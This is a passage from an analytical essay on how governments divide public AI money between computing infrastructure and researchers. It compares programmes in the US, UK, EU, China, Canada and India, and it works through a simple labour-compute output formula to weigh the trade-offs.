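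Other policies make the United States less attractive to researchers. In the same week, the government proposed a new fee on work permits for foreign graduates, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's 2026 index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with most of the drop in the latest year. Visa rules, politics and better offers elsewhere may all have contributed, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of research cuts.

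Thousands of scientists have objected to a separate proposal that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research to fund. Kratsios says applicants have become less ambitious and that awards will still depend on merit. The more basic criticism is that his strategy relies on academic research that the budget would cut by more than half.

### A public research cloud

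Academics who want computing power for AI can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF started as a pilot in 2024. It gives them time on government supercomputers and access to machines and services that companies contribute. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a full version.

The government has since committed much less than the task force wanted. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a new operations centre in San Diego, with $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. Another $100 million will support regional computing hubs, initially ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). Together, these commitments are about 5 percent of the task force's figure, not counting the value of contributed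 machines.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised an exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second) in Edinburgh and a network of AI machines for researchers. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion of the promised funding, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. In June 2025 the Labour government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and up to £1 billion to expand the AI network twentyfold by 2030.

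The British government argues that the country's researchers and start-ups need machines they can afford and that the country should not depend entirely on foreign suppliers. The network's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. The best criticism is that government support stops and starts. Researchers can't plan a four-year project around a machine that may disappear at the next election, and a university can't easily hire the engineers to run it.

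In June 2026, laboratories at Oxford and University College London (UCL) received £60 million. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports that the government recognised it could not compete with big technology companies on cash and compute. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, or about what OpenAI was reportedly spending on experiments every five days in 2025. It would also pay for 600 researcher-years if a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads.

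Those researchers also need machines, which weakens the case for funding people instead of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, £60 million would rent about 4,600 H100s for a year, slightly fewer chips than Isambard-AI has. A laboratory that can use Isambard-AI for free can spend much more of its grant on salaries, so the two British programmes depend on each other. Britain's main research funder also plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, so planned public spending on AI research and on compute is now about equal.

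The European Union's largest plan is for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five of them in February 2025. It argued that Europe had researchers and start-ups but not the machines to train very large models, and compared the plan to CERN, the shared physics laboratory near Geneva. Private investors would own part of each site and pay much of the cost.

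Nobody has shown that the European AI gigafactories would have enough customers. Unlike CERN, which built machines that no company wanted to build, a gigafactory would sell a service that American cloud companies already sell. Few European companies train models that need 100,000 chips. If the sites end up renting chips to ordinary businesses, they will make the supply of computing power more secure but will not produce a leading European model.

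Under separate plans for research, the Commission promised in October 2025 to spend up to €600 million on giving scientists more computing time and €58 million on networks that train and attract AI researchers. It also promised to double the AI research budget to more than €3 billion a year. The sums for compute and training do not fairly measure the whole effort, since most research grants also pay salaries. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors had criticised the Commission's earlier AI plans for vague investment targets and weak monitoring of results.

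### China, Canada and India

China's government spends on chips, data centres, companies and science through central ministries, cities and state investment funds. No single AI budget covers all of this spending. Since 2022 a national programme has placed data centres in regions with cheap electricity, and direct investment in it had reached 43.5 billion yuan by mid-2024. In 2025 a state-backed fund with 60 billion yuan began investing in AI companies. Since August 2025 the government's stated aim has been adoption, and it wants use of AI agents and other new AI products to exceed 70 percent in key sectors by 2027.

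Local governments and companies built more of these data centres than they could find users for. Early in 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the newly built capacity was unused. Many sites had been designed for training, which had become less profitable, or were too far from users to answer their requests quickly.

China spends about 7 percent of its research money on basic research, compared with around 15 percent in the United States, though its spending on basic research has been growing quickly. American officials draw conflicting lessons from this. *Science A New Golden Age* warns that China has matched American research spending and can direct large sums to basic science, but it also says that some competitors, which it does not name, have ample state funding and lag far behind in original research. China's universities have still produced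 skilled people. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad.

Canada has shifted its AI funding from researchers to computing infrastructure. Its 2017 national AI strategy, the first in the world, put C$125 million mainly into research chairs and three institutes, in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton. By 2024 the government was worried that researchers and start-ups were leaving for lack of compute, and it promised C$2 billion for access to compute and new data centres. The 2025 budget included C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from money the government had already provided for.

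Part of the first C$2 billion supports Cohere, a Canadian AI company that rents capacity in an Ontario data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. Critics question how sovereign such compute is, since the chips and the operator are both American. Critics of the older strategy point out that Canada trained excellent researchers and helped to start modern AI, but foreign companies earned most of the money. Buying chips doesn't obviously solve that problem, which also depends on investment, customers and salaries. In late 2025 the government also returned to funding people, with C$1.7 billion to recruit researchers in all fields.

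India has published the clearest breakdown of its AI funding. Its cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, in March 2024. It allotted 45.6 billion to compute, 19 billion to start-ups and 9 billion to training in AI skills. The government pays part of the price when researchers and companies rent chips from private suppliers, and doesn't buy most of the chips itself. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips for less than a dollar an hour each. The stated aims are to make AI affordable and to have models that work in Indian languages.

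Spending on the IndiaAI Mission has been slow. For 2025–26 the Indian government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission and later cut the figure to 8 billion. The mission's compute subsidy does little about the country's shortage of research. India spends about 0.6 percent of its national income on research and development, well under a third of China's share.

### What public machines have produced

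Public computing programmes usually report how many people used them. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. The NSF also reports that it had supported over 800 projects by September 2026. Such figures show demand, but not what users would have done without the programme.

GovTech reports that one group cut training time from weeks to days for a model that helps diagnose epilepsy and finished a paper, and that a university in Tennessee got access to a supercomputer it could not match on campus. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes students at the University of Utah testing whether compressed language models are still reliable. Most of these projects apply or evaluate AI, which is useful but would show up only indirectly, if at all, in a measurement of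 algorithmic progress.

Public machines have also trained complete models:

| Model | Machine | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters, 2022 | Jean Zay, France | An international group of about 1,000 volunteers |
| Mistral 7B, 2023 | Partly Leonardo, Italy | A French start-up |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | Swiss universities and the national computing centre |

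BLOOM was open and covered 46 languages, but other models soon outperformed it. Apertus was also well behind the leading models at release, but it gave researchers a large model with published training data and code, which most companies don't provide. Mistral 7B was the most competitive for its size. Its developers also had help from several commercial cloud providers, and the company's founders had come from DeepMind and Meta. Many other groups had access to the Italian machine and produced nothing similar, which suggests that experienced people made much of the difference. The start-up Sarvam AI also used India's subsidised chips to build a model with 105 billion parameters, which it introduced in February 2026.

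Public computing's clearest contribution to AI methods is still the 2014 work on attention, which Canadian public computing centres supported. A similarly important method that depended on one of the large public AI machines built since 2023 is hard to find. However, most of these machines are too new for that to mean much, and companies now specialise in the largest experiments.

Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) proposes that the NSF run a small round of projects in which institutions share computing power, then publish what the projects cost and who gained access to resources they needed. Klosowski runs a company that works on such sharing, so he has an interest in the idea. NAIRR could also compare the later work of applicants it narrowly accepted with that of applicants it narrowly rejected. The difference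 would be a reasonable estimate of what the computing time achieved.

### The case for a compute-led strategy

The main economic argument for funding compute over research is that research findings spread more easily than computing capacity. A country can use the Transformer without paying for its discovery, but a data centre serves only those with access to it. If the rest of the world publishes its methods, a small country that spends heavily on research gives most of the benefit to others. It may do better to buy machines and apply what others find.

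Governments can block the sale of chips, as the US controls on China have shown, or limit access to cloud services. A country with its own data centres can keep using them during a dispute, but it may be unable to replace the machines, because nearly every country depends on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan.

Compute may also attract researchers. Academics typically have only a few GPUs, so a university with thousands of available chips would be an appealing place to work. But there is little direct evidence that researchers move for this reason, and salaries, visas and colleagues matter too.

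Governments can also add compute faster than they can train researchers. A data centre can open in two or three years, while a PhD student who starts in 2026 will finish around 2030 and take longer to lead a research group. If AI agents take over more research work, chips will also supply some of the labour. A government that expects this soon has less reason to train people for a job that may change before they are ready, though it still needs people who can judge what the agents produce.

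### The case against it

Hardware loses value quickly. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much performance per dollar each year, the rate Barnett used, a £27 million cluster will match today's £100 million cluster in five years. A cluster falls behind those of the leading companies even faster, because training compute at the frontier is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a machine that could complete a leading training run in one month today would need more than five years to complete a leading run three years from now. A government therefore needs a permanent budget for compute to keep its position.

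Researchers take longer to train than computing hardware takes to build, but their skills last longer than the hardware. The long training time is often used as an argument against research funding, because the results come too late for the next election. It also means that a country that lets a generation of researchers leave can't quickly repair the damage. The American engineer Vannevar Bush made this point in his 1945 report to the US president, which led to the creation of the NSF. *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026) recounts that Bush wanted scholarships and fellowships to replace the scientists whom the war had taken out of training and research. He also warned that a nation which relied on others for basic knowledge would be "slow in its industrial progress".

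That warning is too strong as a general rule. The United States became the leading industrial power while European universities did much of the basic science, and Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of the frontier partly by using others' methods. But both had strong engineers and scientists of their own. SCSP also points out that Bush's premise, that universities make discoveries and industry applies them, fits AI badly now because companies have the most advanced tools.

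Small states can't match company budgets. Britain's plan to expand its AI network will cost up to £1 billion over several years, which equals about 12 days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A public network of that size can support many academic experiments, but it isn't enough for a country to compete in building the largest models.

The supply of freely available ideas is also shrinking because companies publish less than they used to. If the important methods stay secret, a country with chips but few researchers will have to wait for someone to publish or leak those methods, or rent finished models from a foreign company.

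More investment doesn't reliably produce a proportionate lead. The Next Web reports that Stanford HAI's index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at under 3 percent, although private AI investment is 23 times higher in the United States. The investment figure overstates the difference in resources because it excludes Chinese state funding. Distillation and published American research also help explain the small gap.

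### Dividing one research budget

The formula that Greenblatt used to analyse Anthropic's research gives a rough idea of what is at stake:

output ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times the compute with the same labour gives 10^0.45 ≈ 2.8 times the output. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times. Increasing both tenfold gives ten times the output, more than the two separate gains added together.

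If a government starts from nothing with a budget of 100, and prices don't change with the amount it buys, the formula gives the most research when it spends 55 on labour and 45 on compute. An even split yields over 99 percent as much. Spending 75 on compute yields 82 percent, and spending 90 yields 54 percent. A government can therefore choose a good split without knowing the exact exponents, but a very one-sided split wastes much of the budget.

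The best use of new money depends on what a country already has. This table shows how much 50 units of new spending would multiply output in two hypothetical countries.

| Starting position | 50 more on compute | 50 more on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 100, compute 10 | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Labour 10, compute 100 | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |

The first country looks a little like Canada in 2024, with well-known researchers and few large machines. A plan that puts nearly all new money into chips could be right for it and badly wrong for the second country. You can't tell from new announcements alone which of the two situations a government is in. India's 44 percent for compute is close to the formula's 45 only by coincidence, because most of the rest goes to start-ups, applications and general skills rather than research labour.

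The exponents are also guesses about one American company. With 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, ten times the compute would give about five times the output, while ten times the labour would only about double it.

A company can hire from the whole world and move its best people to the most promising project, but a government that suddenly pays for ten times as many AI researchers will mostly raise salaries or fund weaker projects until universities have trained more. Researchers can also leave the country, taking the public investment in their training with them. But some researchers will teach, start companies or improve other fields, none of which counts as output in a formula for one company's AI research.

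Anthropic can give one team most of its research chips for a week, whereas a national machine is shared by hundreds of projects, each of which may get too little time to test a method near full size. The formula also assumes that all knowledge comes from the country's own research. Most of the methods a small country uses come from abroad, and its own researchers are valuable partly because they can understand and apply those methods.

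### Leadership, adoption, security and science

Some disagreements about national strategies come from different goals. A government that wants a domestic company to build the world's leading AI models needs that company to have a very large cluster, a research team that can find unpublished methods, and steady funding for both. Only American and Chinese companies clearly have all three today. Public funding elsewhere can support a specialised or open model, but it would have to grow enormously to support a leading one.

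Adopting AI requires much less research. A hospital that wants AI to summarise patient records needs a good model at a reasonable price, usable data, staff who know how to check the results and rules that allow its use. It can usually rent the compute. A government that wants adoption may gain more from training doctors and civil servants than from funding either a gigafactory or a laboratory for new AI methods. China's adoption targets partly reflect this goal, although it also wants to lead in AI.

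A government that wants security of supply needs enough domestic compute to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdraws. Running an existing model takes far less compute than training a leading one, so a government could meet this goal with modest data centres, copies of good open models and engineers to maintain them. Contracts with suppliers in several countries would also help. A huge training cluster that relies on one foreign company for chips, software and spare parts might add little security.

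Advancing science requires grants across many fields, clean datasets, laboratories and shared machines. The Genesis Mission is meant to advance science, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it produces a better chatbot. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing existing scientific datasets for AI still takes a huge amount of effort. Funding that work may help a chemist more than access to extra chips.

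One machine can serve several of these goals, but not always at the same time. If a start-up uses all of Isambard-AI for a month to train a national language model, hundreds of university projects have to wait. The people who allocate the machine's hours then have to decide which goal comes first, even if the government that paid for it has not ranked them.
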